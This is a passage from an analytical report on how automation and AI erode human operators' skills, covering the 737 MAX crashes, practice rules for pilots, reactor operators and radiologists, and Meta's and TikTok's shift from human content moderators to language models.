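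*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) assumes instead that a firm needs its workers' skill only when the AI fails. Its model separates the quality of the AI's work from how often the AI fails. Fewer failures reduce how often the firm needs skilled people, but better work does not. Workers in the model learn best from a system that mostly works and occasionally fails, so a firm may involve them most when reliability is moderate. In both models, a machine that almost never fails leaves little reason to pay for skill.

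Gan and Gan's assumption of independent evidence is weaker. Radiologists and AI find many of the same mammograms difficult (*Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between human and AI mistakes on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people answered 62.5% correctly and an AI model 65.3%. If their mistakes had been independent, the panels would also have been right on about 62.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, but they were right on only 36.7%.

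When panels could see three AI-suggested answers, they were right on only 20.6% of the questions the AI got wrong, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues did not establish what caused the drop, but fading skill is an unlikely explanation because the drop appeared without any long period of disuse. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, likewise found that people gained from AI suggestions mainly by adopting correct ones, not by overruling wrong ones.

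Because some of the staff's mistakes overlap with the checker's, a real team would probably catch fewer errors than the model predicts while the checker is working. The overlap also makes the staff's skill less useful at those times, so an organisation has even less reason to maintain it. The figures for outages do not depend on independence, because the staff then work alone. But if the checker failed because the work had changed, the staff would face cases that nobody had practised, and those figures could be too high.

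The model may also be too optimistic about recovery, because it assumes that the organisation starts rebuilding skill as soon as the checker fails. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) describes workers who choose whether to use AI by copying colleagues who do better, and whose skill grows with practice and fades with AI use. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, experts take up AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. But once everyone depends on AI, in one of the paper's examples, they go back to working without it only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. A person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and does badly at first, so few colleagues follow.

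The speed of relearning determines how hard it is to go back. When Lambiotte doubled the speed of both learning and forgetting, the threshold rose from 0.32 to 0.49, but faster forgetting alone did not change it. The model is theoretical and fits independent professionals better than an airline, which can order its pilots to practise. Still, it suggests that recovering within ten periods requires someone with the authority to organise the recovery.

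Real hospitals and airlines should therefore not use the percentages in Gan and Gan's table as a guide. The reserve formula is more widely useful because it doesn't depend on why the staff have too little skill, or on whether skill and the checker are substitutes. It needs only a standard, a rate of loss and a training time, which an employer can try to measure.

### When the loss matters

These results suggest when an organisation should worry about losing skill.

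| | Lost skill is dangerous if | Lost skill matters little if |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of failures | They are so rare that people get no practice | They are frequent enough to keep people in practice |
| Onset | The machine fails suddenly | There is time to retrain people or bring in experts |
| Length | Many decisions go wrong before skill returns | The machine is back before much work has passed |
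| Visibility | The machine keeps giving plausible but wrong answers | Everyone can see that it has stopped |
| Stopping the work | Stopping is impossible or dangerous | The task can wait |
| Timing of errors | Errors are more common during an outage | Errors are no more common than usual |
| Other checks | There are none, or the same fault disables them | An independent checker is still working |

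If the task can safely wait, or an independent checker is good enough alone, the other conditions hardly matter. Otherwise they determine how much damage a loss of skill can do. A hidden failure is especially bad because the staff don't know to become stricter or start retraining, so they may keep missing errors at the rate the model gives for the start of an outage.

The earlier break-even calculation depends on the share of *errors* that arrive during outages. This equals the share of time the checker is down only if errors are equally common throughout. Suppose the strongest checker is down 5% of the time, but errors are about 4.4 times as common while it is down. Roughly 19% of all errors then arrive during outages, and without recovery the checker has lost its advantage. This could happen if a software update both disabled the checker and introduced new faults, or if an attacker waited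 for an outage.

An aircraft in flight meets most of the conditions that make lost skill dangerous. A hospital whose mammography software stops working can usually postpone the readings or go back to two radiologists, so the greater risk there is software that gets worse without anyone noticing. A driverless taxi can often stop, though the stranded cars in Wuhan and San Francisco showed that stopping isn't always safe or harmless.

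### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing relied on a human backstop in the 737 MAX without testing it under realistic conditions. The aircraft's new MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing a total of 346 people.

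According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it immediately and follow a memorised procedure to cut power to the motor moving the nose down. Partly for that reason, Boeing classed the failure as "major", a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determined how much protection the design needed.

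Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the simulator reproduced only the movement that MCAS would cause, not the faulty sensor behind it. In the real aircraft, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The airline crews therefore had to find the important problem among several, which the test pilots did not have to do.

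Three crews faced the failure. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser trim motor and landed safely. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was already pitching down so strongly that they had to keep pulling on the controls. Shortly before the crash, the power seems to have come back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

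Boeing had an early warning that pilots might respond too slowly to MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the test. It later decided that pilots could respond within four seconds, which helped keep the failure in the "major" category, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The slow response was a good reason to test more pilots with all the alarms sounding, although a single case does not establish how long a typical pilot needs. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong, CBS News reports.

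The crashes are not clear evidence of deskilling. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both captains had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours and the Lion Air first officer for more than 4,200, though the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Total hours do not rule out a loss of skill, because they don't show how much recent practice a pilot has had. But the confusing alarms, and the fact that most pilots had never been told MCAS existed, are enough to explain much of the crews' difficulty. Human operators can therefore fail as a backstop even when their skills are intact, and a practice requirement alone would not have fixed the problem in this case.

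The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm a failure might cause before they assume pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions. The FAA (2022) listed three safety issues in MCAS itself: its use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the nose. Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors, acts only once per event and cannot push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. These changes give pilots more time to intervene.

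## How an operator's skill can be kept up under automation

An organisation that still needs a person to step in can try to keep that person's skill up. It can require recent practice, plant known errors in the work, have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's, or switch the machine off for a while. Regulators and employers already use most of these measures, usually without having tested whether they preserve how well people perform unaided.

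### Minimum recent practice

American nuclear regulators set one of the clearest minimums for practice. The US federal regulation *Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires power reactor operators to work a certain number of shifts every quarter. Airline pilots have a similar rule, which Gan and Gan compare with the nuclear one, and so do American radiologists who read mammograms.

| Job | Minimum recent work | To return after falling short |
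|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operator | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | 40 hours on shift under another operator's direction |
| Research reactor operator | Four hours a quarter | Six hours under direction |
| Airline pilot | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days | Three takeoffs and landings in a simulator or under supervision |
| Radiologist reading mammograms | 960 examinations in two years | Up to 240 examinations under supervision |

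None of these rules requires unaided work, so they are weaker than a rule that sets a minimum amount of unaided practice. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* defines active work as holding a licensed position on a shift and carrying out its duties. An operator who spends 56 hours watching a plant run smoothly therefore meets the minimum. Radiologists can also meet their own minimum with software marking every image.

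The nuclear rules partly make up for this with tests and drills. Operators must pass an operating test every year. The standard programme also has them practise starting the reactor up and shutting it down each year, along with emergencies such as a loss of coolant or electrical power. They can practise the emergencies in a simulator. These drills are closer to what a backstop needs, because an operator could work a whole career without meeting a serious leak.

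The legal minimum of takeoffs and landings for airline pilots looks low. The long-haul first officers in the Munich simulator study averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, which is more than twice the minimum, yet they flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Takeoffs and landings also provide little practice in navigating without the computer, which gave experienced pilots much more trouble than hand flying did.

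Automation can also leave too little work for every operator to stay in practice. In the Swedish screening trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. With the same cut, an American radiologist who used to read 1,500 mammograms in two years would read 840 and fall below the minimum for staying qualified. A clinic could keep its radiologists qualified by employing fewer of them, or by giving them readings that the software had made unnecessary.

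There is little evidence that any of these numbers is right. Recent practice predicts skill, but a regulator can't tell from that whether three landings are enough or whether ten would be much better. US rules for new reactor designs create a separate class of operator for "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, whose safety is meant to depend less on operators' actions. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* makes the plant's owner responsible for training these operators. It makes sense to tie the amount of practice to how much the design relies on people, provided the designers have judged that reliance correctly.

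### Encouraging pilots to fly by hand

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), an alert to airlines, reported an increase in pilots' handling errors and warned that constant use of the autopilot does not reinforce manual skills. It set no quota for manual flying but urged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand in training and on ordinary flights when the workload was low.

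The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA could not tell how often airline pilots flew by hand. Its auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines. Only two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One of the airlines that discouraged it allowed it only in "low-threat" surroundings, and managers there admitted that their pilots rarely if ever flew in such surroundings. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but nobody had checked the figure across the industry.

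Training did not fill the gap. None of the nine airlines' initial simulator programmes stated how much time pilots had to spend flying by hand, and one airline encouraged crews to use full automation in the simulator. Pilots were also relying on the autopilot to pass tests meant to establish whether they could fly. A pilot who examined colleagues for the FAA said that most of them turned it on as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of a mistake.

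The main change since then has been in simulator training. Airlines had until 2019 to comply with a rule that added several hand-flown exercises, including recovering from a stall and flying without reliable airspeed readings. The crew of Air France flight 447 had failed at both. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) also encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and perhaps whole flights.

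The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is not binding, repeats this advice in much more detail. It says that pilots on average still fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually takeoff and landing. It also warns that many of the standard exercises are too familiar to pilots to measure underlying skill. As a better test, it suggests having a pilot fly the last 20 miles to a runway by eye, without automatic throttle or displays showing which way to steer.

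European regulators are more cautious. According to EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), some European airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height. EASA wants airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise with passengers on board, and to monitor flight data to see whether hand flying makes flights less precise.

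The FAA advises airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It prefers to let captains judge when conditions are suitable, and a quota could push a tired pilot to practise in bad weather near the end of the month. But airlines can't find out how much practice is enough without recording how much pilots do. Aircraft already record when the autopilot is on, so an airline could measure each pilot's hand flying and compare it with simulator scores without setting a quota.

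### Simulators and sessions without the machine

Simulators avoid most of the risk of practising on passengers or patients. Gan and Gan cite a medical review in which simulation with repeated practice and feedback taught specific skills better than ordinary clinical training did. It is less certain whether simulation can also reproduce the variety of real cases.

Airline simulator training has a related weakness, in that its emergencies are often predictable. The auditors describe a 2013 NASA study that gave pilots both predictable and less predictable versions of emergencies. The responses pilots had practised did not seem to carry over well to surprises. Landman and colleagues (2018) found in a small experiment that pilots who had trained on varied, unpredictable problems handled a new, surprising one better than those who had trained on predictable ones. An airline can therefore get more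 from the same simulator hours by not telling crews what will go wrong.

The simplest way to keep operators in practice is to have them do some of their real work without automation. The Japanese hospital that put AI in only half of its colonoscopy rooms did this, though preserving skill may not have been its aim. Its doctors maintained their unaided detection, but no comparison group had AI all the time, so the rooms without AI may not be why.

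### False threats on the baggage scanner

Airport baggage screeners have worked for decades with threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the machine shows that the threat was false and removes it, so nobody searches the bag for a weapon that isn't there. If the screener misses it, a message appears. Each inserted image adds a few seconds to the screening.

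False threats could help in two ways. They give screeners feedback, which they otherwise almost never get about a bomb they have missed, and they make threats less rare, which matters because people miss more of what they seldom see. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that several attempts to fix this problem failed. People did catch more of the rare targets after the search was interrupted by short periods in which targets were common and they learned at once whether they were right. They improved because they became more willing to report a target, not because their perception was sharper, so the method also produces some extra false alarms.

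That experiment used volunteers in a laboratory. Showing that false threat images help working screeners catch real threats is much harder, because screeners so rarely encounter real bombs. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons or explosives through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although American screeners had worked with false threat images for years. The images therefore did not guarantee good detection, but the tests covered searches of people as well as bags, and screeners might have done even worse without the images.

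There is better evidence that false threats are useful for measurement. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) used them to test a European rule that screeners must take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes. For four months, some screeners at one airport worked for up to an hour at a time. Their detection rate held steady when the workload was low or average, but when it was high they sped up and found fewer false threats as the hour went on. An employer can learn this only by collecting the results, and the US Government Accountability Office found in 2016 that some American airports had not been reporting theirs.

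To test whether a person catches what the software misses, an organisation has to plant errors that the software leaves unmarked. If the software marks a false gun in a baggage scan, the exercise tests only whether the screener responds to an alarm. In other work, the employer also has to stop planted errors from doing harm, for example by making sure that no hospital sends a recall letter for an invented patient. Britain's breast screening programme avoids this problem by testing its mammogram readers on separate sets of 60 difficult past cases. This measures their skill, but they know they are being tested, so the results are a weaker guide to how carefully they look during routine work.

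### Judging before the machine does

People who record their own judgement before seeing the machine's have to do the task themselves and cannot simply follow wrong advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people online to change the ingredients of meals to reduce carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to decide first and could then revise their choice. Others saw the advice only after a delay or only if they asked for it.

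Overall, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong advice than when they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, but people still sometimes followed it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this error most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others, so those most likely to rely on the machine may gain least from a prompt to think.

Committing to an answer can also make people ignore good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording findings first did not make the work take longer, which removes one common objection to the practice.

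A rule that operators look for themselves before consulting software may not be enough if nothing enforces it. American radiologists were supposed to read each mammogram themselves before turning on the marks from an older generation of detection software. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 500,000 mammograms read with that software and 130,000 read without it, and found no improvement in accuracy. Radiologists who worked both ways found a smaller share of cancers when they had the software. The study was observational and did not record whether radiologists had looked first, but it suggests that employers should not assume they do. Software can enforce the rule by withholding the marks until the radiologist has entered a reading.

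These studies are mainly about bias, and a design that reduces bias may not preserve skill. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested learning, also with decisions about food. People who made their own choice before seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation made better decisions but did not learn. People did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and they had to work out the answer themselves. In a later experiment with 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) found that unaided decisions improved more when the AI explained how its choice differed from the one a person would probably make.

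All of these learners were beginners at a simple task. For an expert, making a judgement first is at least regular practice, which may preserve a skill even if it teaches nothing new. No long trial has tested this. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose similar points of friction for people who supervise AI agents, along with job rotation and routines that preserve their skills. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to the requests they approve. People could also stop paying attention to a prompt to think if it appears hundreds of times a day.

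### Holding AI back from trainees

Trainees have the most to lose when a machine does the tasks they need to practise, and some hospitals have begun to control which AI tools they use. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, because the executive in charge of its teaching fears that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) describes hospitals adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills and independent judgement. It is too early to know whether these precautions work.

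Trainees and other less-experienced endoscopists find adenomas in fewer patients when they work without AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. With AI, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 6.9 more patients per hundred (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 11.0). The paper also cites research in which trainees needed about 450 examinations before they missed fewer than a quarter of adenomas. At that rate, a trainee who did all 450 without AI would find no adenoma in about 31 patients in whom AI would have helped to find one.

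That number probably overstates the harm to those patients. AI made no clear difference to the detection of advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, although the trials were too small to rule out a benefit. A supervisor watching the screen may also catch some of what the trainee misses.

The trials do not show whether doctors who train with AI or those who train without it would later perform better unaided. That matters because trainees who find few adenomas tend to go on finding few after they qualify. Altal and colleagues conclude that AI deserves further testing as a training aid, but they do not claim that it produces more competent doctors. The Turkish school experiment suggests a compromise, since pupils whose AI tutor gave hints instead of answers did no worse in the exam than pupils without AI. A colonoscopy system could wait until the trainee has moved past an adenoma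 before marking it. The trainee would still practise looking for adenomas unaided, and the patient would still benefit from the AI as long as the trainee could easily go back.

Hospitals could adapt medical societies' existing standards for screening colonoscopies by applying them to examinations done without AI. The American society for endoscopists expects doctors to find an adenoma in at least 35% of patients, and its European counterpart expects at least 25%. The Polish doctors would have met the European standard before AI arrived, at 28.4%, and failed it afterwards, at 22.4%, though their patients may not have been comparable with those the standard is meant for. Unlike a minimum number of examinations, a minimum detection rate measures the skill itself.

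### What practice costs patients and passengers

Where the machine improves the result, each case done without it as practice makes the result a little worse for somebody. A rough calculation for colonoscopy shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose AI finds adenomas in 6.9 more patients per hundred, and doctors switch it off for a tenth of examinations to stay in practice:

cost of practice = 0.10 × 6.9 = 0.69 patients per hundred

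Suppose also that this practice prevents the whole six-point fall in unaided detection seen in Poland. It then helps only while the software is unavailable, which is a share *f* of the time:

benefit of practice = *f* × 6.0 patients per hundred

The two are equal when *f* is 0.115. Unless the software is unavailable more than about 11.5% of the time, practising on patients would lead doctors to miss more adenomas than it would help them find. The figures come from different groups of doctors, so this is only an illustration. The case for practice would be stronger if skilled doctors also find growths that the software misses while it is working, and weaker if the hospital could postpone examinations during an outage.

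Much of this loss can be avoided if a machine can check the work afterwards. Radiologists can read a mammogram unaided and then have software look for anything they missed, as in ScreenTrustCAD's extra check. They keep all of their practice and the patient loses nothing, but the hospital saves no reading time. If the hospital used this method for only one mammogram in ten, it could keep most of the time that automation saves.

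A pilot who lands by hand for practice cannot repeat the landing and keep the better result, but airlines can choose good weather and a quiet airport, and the second pilot can watch for errors. The added risk is then probably small, whereas an emergency in which a crew has to fly by hand could kill everyone on board. Practice on real flights is therefore easier to justify than practice on colonoscopy patients, even though a bad landing does more harm than a missed adenoma.

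The people put at risk by an operator's practice are often not the ones who benefit from it. A patient whose adenoma a trainee misses gains nothing from that trainee's skill ten years later. Medicine has long accepted this trade-off because every experienced surgeon once operated for the first time. It is easier to defend when a supervisor is present and patients know about it. Where a simulator or a check afterwards would preserve the skill equally well, patients should not have to take the risk.

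### When to let a skill go

Some skills are not worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen to fix a complication. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

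This is one surgeon's recollection, too optimistic as a general rule. Surgeons still switch to open surgery in a small share of keyhole operations and still open the abdomen for some emergencies, such as heavy bleeding after an injury. But the recollection gives a good reason to let a skill go, which is that people found another way to handle the failures they had kept it for. They had time to find it because surgeons trained in the older method were still working in the same hospitals.

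The comparison with AI is imperfect because a keyhole surgeon gave up one manual skill but learned another, which also helps when something goes wrong. A doctor who lets software find adenomas may learn nothing that helps when the software fails. For that doctor, the equivalent of better keyhole technique would be a second, independent detection system or an easy way to postpone the examination.

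An organisation can also keep only some of its operators in practice. A hospital can have a few surgeons who do open abdominal surgery often enough to stay good at it, and call one of them when a keyhole operation goes wrong. This costs much less than keeping every surgeon in practice, and each of the few gets more cases. It works only if one of them can arrive in time, so it suits large hospitals better than small ones and doesn't suit aircraft.

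Letting a skill lapse is safer if it can be recovered. The US Naval Academy dropped most of its teaching of navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite positioning seemed to make it obsolete. It resumed teaching the subject in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. The Navy could teach the method again because it was in textbooks and some officers still knew it. How to recognise a faint tumour is harder to write down, so a hospital that stops teaching it would need to keep some people who can still do it, and old images for others to learn from.

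## What happens when content reviewers are replaced

Content moderators enforce social media companies' rules about what people may post. A post breaks the rules if people who know them well judge that it does. This makes content moderation an awkward test of replacing the operator, because the operators' own judgement is the standard for measuring the machine. In radiology, a biopsy or two years of follow-up can show whether a mammogram was read correctly, but nothing similar can show whether a Facebook comment was a threat or a joke.

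### How a post is reviewed

Suppose someone writes "I'll kill you if you finish that cake" under a friend's photo. Software estimates how likely the comment is to break each rule. If the estimate is very high, the software removes the comment. If the estimate is moderate, or another user reports the comment, it joins a queue for a human reviewer, who often works for an outside contractor. The reviewer compares it with a written policy, which might ban credible threats but allow obvious jokes, and decides whether it stays. The writer can appeal to have someone review it again. On Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns, a few disputed cases are then decided by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds.

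Companies automated the first step years ago. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are now taking over the reviewer's step and some appeals. The older software struggled with satire and changes in everyday language, according to Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), and language models are supposed to handle both better.

Reviewers and models can both mistakenly remove a harmless post or leave up a harmful one. Stricter moderation usually causes more of the first mistake and fewer of the second.

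### Why companies want to replace reviewers

Human reviewers cannot look at everything posted to a large platform. TikTok (2026) told a committee of British MPs that it removed about 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025, or 0.5% of those published. That implies roughly 35 billion new videos in three months. If people watched each one for 30 seconds, TikTok would need about 400,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day.

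Companies have also never hired enough reviewers for every language. Wired reported in 2018 that Facebook had only one reviewer who spoke Burmese in 2014, while users were spreading hatred of Myanmar's Rohingya minority. A model that read Burmese only moderately well would have been better than one overworked person. Meta (2026) says its newer AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. But Meta's staff have complained that the models make more mistakes outside English.

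Reviewing content can also harm the reviewers. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) quotes Lynda Ouazar, a former moderator whose work included videos of rape, terrorism, self-harm and child sexual exploitation. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a case brought by American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health. Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators and found more distress among those who saw disturbing material more often. A survey cannot prove that the material caused the distress, but few people would doubt that it contributes.

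Protecting reviewers from trauma is a good reason to automate the review of graphic videos, since watching them causes the harm and the rule is usually clear. But sarcasm and political insults rarely traumatise anyone and are harder to judge correctly, so the case for automating those decisions is weaker.

### What better reviewers could add

Critics of replacement say companies never gave human review a fair trial. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by APC, an international network of digital rights groups, describes chronic understaffing and underpaid workers doing very demanding tasks. A model that outperforms an exhausted contractor might not outperform a well-paid specialist with time to read the whole conversation. Futurism's *Suspicious Compliance* reports that GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, wants companies to train all moderators on LGBTQ issues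 and to use AI only to flag posts for human review.

Sending posts to reviewers who understand them may matter as much as training. A 2022 review that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed a disproportionate number of Arabic posts during the 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. One possible reason was that posts had gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect.

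Even trained reviewers often make mistakes by their employers' standards. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases. The Verge reported in 2019 that reviewers at a contractor's site in Phoenix usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, against an accuracy target of 95%. A second employee judged accuracy by rechecking a sample of decisions, so these scores measure how often two trained people agree.

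Academic studies find much more disagreement, though mostly among people with little training. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2017) asked online workers whether more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, with about ten workers judging each comment. Their agreement was 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ross and colleagues (2016) found even lower agreement about whether tweets on refugees were hateful, and giving people a written definition did not make their judgements more consistent. If a policy is vague, training reviewers to read it carefully may not make them agree much more.

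When the pandemic began in the spring of 2020, YouTube sent many of its reviewers home and let its software remove more videos without a human check. It took down about 11.4 million videos from April to June, nearly twice as many as in the previous three months. Users appealed about 325,000 of the removals and won roughly half the time, up from a quarter of the time before. YouTube brought back more human review that autumn. It had chosen to remove too much rather than too little, and its software was far cruder than today's language models, so the episode is better evidence of the value of a second look than of how well a current model would do.

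### Meta's switch to language models

In 2025 Meta said only that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. On 19 March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years". Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that it would also rely less on outside contractors, which have included Accenture. Meta promised to switch only where the AI consistently did better than its existing methods, and to keep people in charge of the riskiest decisions.

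The change came faster than that timetable suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that language models already handled about half of the review requests that had previously gone to people. Meta planned to raise that share to at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost was the reason. Some employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that Meta had too few ways to measure how well they worked. Meta rejected the criticism.

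By July users were complaining that they could not reach a person. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged her accounts for deletion in March for supposed fraud, rejected her appeal a week later and told her she could not ask for another review. More than 60,000 people signed a petition for human review of appeals. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. It has not published how many appeals are read by a person, so outsiders cannot tell whether Hanson's case was an exception.

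In October the complaints became political when the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused Meta of restricting his posts before the election. Meta blamed technical errors. That month Meta also suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta first blamed unusually heavy activity on the account and the next day said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles.

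On 25 November, the Guardian published accounts from Meta staff, who described "skeleton teams" after layoffs, with some groups losing half or two-thirds of their people. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Staff said the AI missed nuance, wrongly removed posts and left users with fewer ways to get mistakes corrected.

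*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, a monthly rate about six times as high. But the group can count only the cases it hears about, and more people may report takedowns once the subject is in the news.

It is also unclear how many of these mistakes came from language models. Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts that The New York Times asked about in July, and its explanation for the No Kings suspension involved a security system. The cases show that Meta's automation makes serious mistakes that users struggle to correct, but not that language models make more mistakes than the reviewers did.

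### What Meta's figures leave out

Meta's answer to the critics is that its tests show the models doing better than people.

| | Announced in March 2026 | Repeated in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered | Adult sexual solicitation | An average, with no list of categories |
| Mistakes | More than 60% fewer | 13% fewer |
| Violations found | Twice as many | 10% more |
| Compared with | Meta's review teams | "Humans" |

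The first column covers one category, which Meta presumably chose for its good result, while the second is an average, so the lower figures do not mean that the models got worse. Meta said the November figures came from its "latest tests", but it had given the same two numbers to the Financial Times in June. Either the models had not improved in five months or Meta had not updated the figures.

Neither announcement gives the error rate itself. If reviewers wrongly decide 10% of posts, 13% fewer mistakes would mean 13 million fewer in every billion decisions, but if they wrongly decide 2%, it would mean 2.6 million fewer. Meta also does not say how many posts it tested, in which languages, or whether a "mistake" includes leaving up a harmful post. The models could do much worse than people in one language and still make fewer mistakes on average. Meta does not say whether the people in the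 comparison were specialists or contractors working under time pressure, which is what the critics most want to know.

Finding more violations while making fewer mistakes would still be an improvement, because a company cannot get both just by being stricter. The missing details matter because, if the results hold for ordinary posts, keeping the old system would mean more wrongful removals and more harmful posts left up. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), the Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed the plan's possible benefits but urged Meta to publish its test results and submit to independent review.

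### TikTok's cuts

TikTok, too, said in August 2025 that it would concentrate moderation in fewer places and use more AI, according to AFP's *TikTok's UK content moderation jobs at risk in AI shift* (2025). The plan put more than 400 London jobs at risk. TikTok told MPs that its evidence suggested the change would make moderation faster and more effective, but the MPs complained that it had shared neither the data nor its risk assessment. TikTok replied that it would continue to combine AI with human moderators and that it publishes enforcement statistics every quarter, according to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025).

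Those statistics do not answer the MPs' question. TikTok says that, of the violating videos it removed in late 2025, it removed 99.2% before anyone reported them. A harmful video that nobody caught does not lower that percentage. TikTok had penalised an educational post by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* objects that such figures also depend on how TikTok defines a violation. A wrongly removed video counts as a success unless someone corrects the decision.

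TikTok also removed 2.8 million videos for misinformation in that quarter, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. It may have become better at finding them, or there may have been more to find. The chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee drew the same distinction when questioning Meta's representative at a hearing in March 2026: "You say finding them; I am asking how much is actually on your platform" (*Follow-up on Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms inquiry*, 2026).

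### Where the answer key comes from

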